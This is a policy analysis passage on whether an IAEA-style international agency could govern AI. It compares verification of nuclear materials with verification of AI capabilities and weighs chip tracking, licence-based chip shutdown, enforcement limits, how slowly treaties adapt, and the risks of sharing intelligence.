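Many writers have dismissed the idea of an "IAEA for AI". Krawec observes that they usually do so on general grounds, such as differences in the technology or the difficulty of enforcement, without examining particular tools. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues more specifically that AI capabilities have no physical equivalent to the centrifuges and isotopes that nuclear inspectors can count and measure. Inspectors can also check a plant's uranium without matching its engineers' expertise,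 whereas testing what an AI system can do requires ability comparable to the developer's. Without a solution to this problem, the paper argues, governments would copy the institution without the knowledge that makes it work.

Supporters of chip tracking can reply that they would count hardware and check how operators use it, not measure capabilities, and that hardware is as physical as a centrifuge. This reply is partly right, but it relies on training size as a measure of danger, so the objection still applies wherever that measure fails. The paper also understates how hard nuclear inspection was. Inspectors at Tarmiya needed outside experts to work out what they had seen.

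A second criticism concerns enforcement. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the IAEA works with states' consent and cannot enforce its findings alone, and that an AI agency would face the same limits. The IAEA's experience with North Korea and Iran supports this. Chips differ from uranium, however, in how much control could be built into them. The IAEA has never been able to switch off a centrifuge, but manufacturers could design chips to slow down or stop unless they regularly received a new licence. A state that expelled inspectors would then gradually lose the use of its declared chips.

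Existing chips have no licensing system secure enough to enforce the agreement. The draft's commentary cites an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop protections that could withstand covert attacks by a capable state. Governments might also refuse to buy chips that a rival could disable, so the ability to disable chips, which makes enforcement possible, could keep governments out of the agreement.

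*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) warns that AI develops faster than diplomacy and that companies could gain too much influence over their regulator. Governments took six years after discovering Iraq's programme to agree on the Additional Protocol. Over six years at the central rate, the significant quantity for chips would fall from 145,000 to about 200, which supports the concern about speed. The draft treaty would let the head of its technical body change numerical limits immediately for 30 days, pending approval. That could keep a threshold up to date, but it could not give inspectors a new right of access if they found they needed one.

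Outsiders exposed Iran's undeclared enrichment facilities at Natanz and Fordow, and the IAEA contributed mainly by establishing what Iran had done. Enthusiasts sometimes overstate the agency's record. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), for example, calls the IAEA's system "a vital role model" and credits it with uncovering the facilities. An AI agency, like the IAEA, would probably depend on outside tips. The draft treaty plans for this by relying on the American and Chinese intelligence services to look for hidden sites, and by giving both governments everything its technical body learns.

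Sharing that much would raise Iran's complaint again that inspection records can serve as a target list. Baker and colleagues note that a similar risk did not stop the United States and the Soviet Union from telling each other where their nuclear weapons were based. But each of those countries could retaliate if attacked. A smaller state that disclosed the locations of its data centers would have much less protection.
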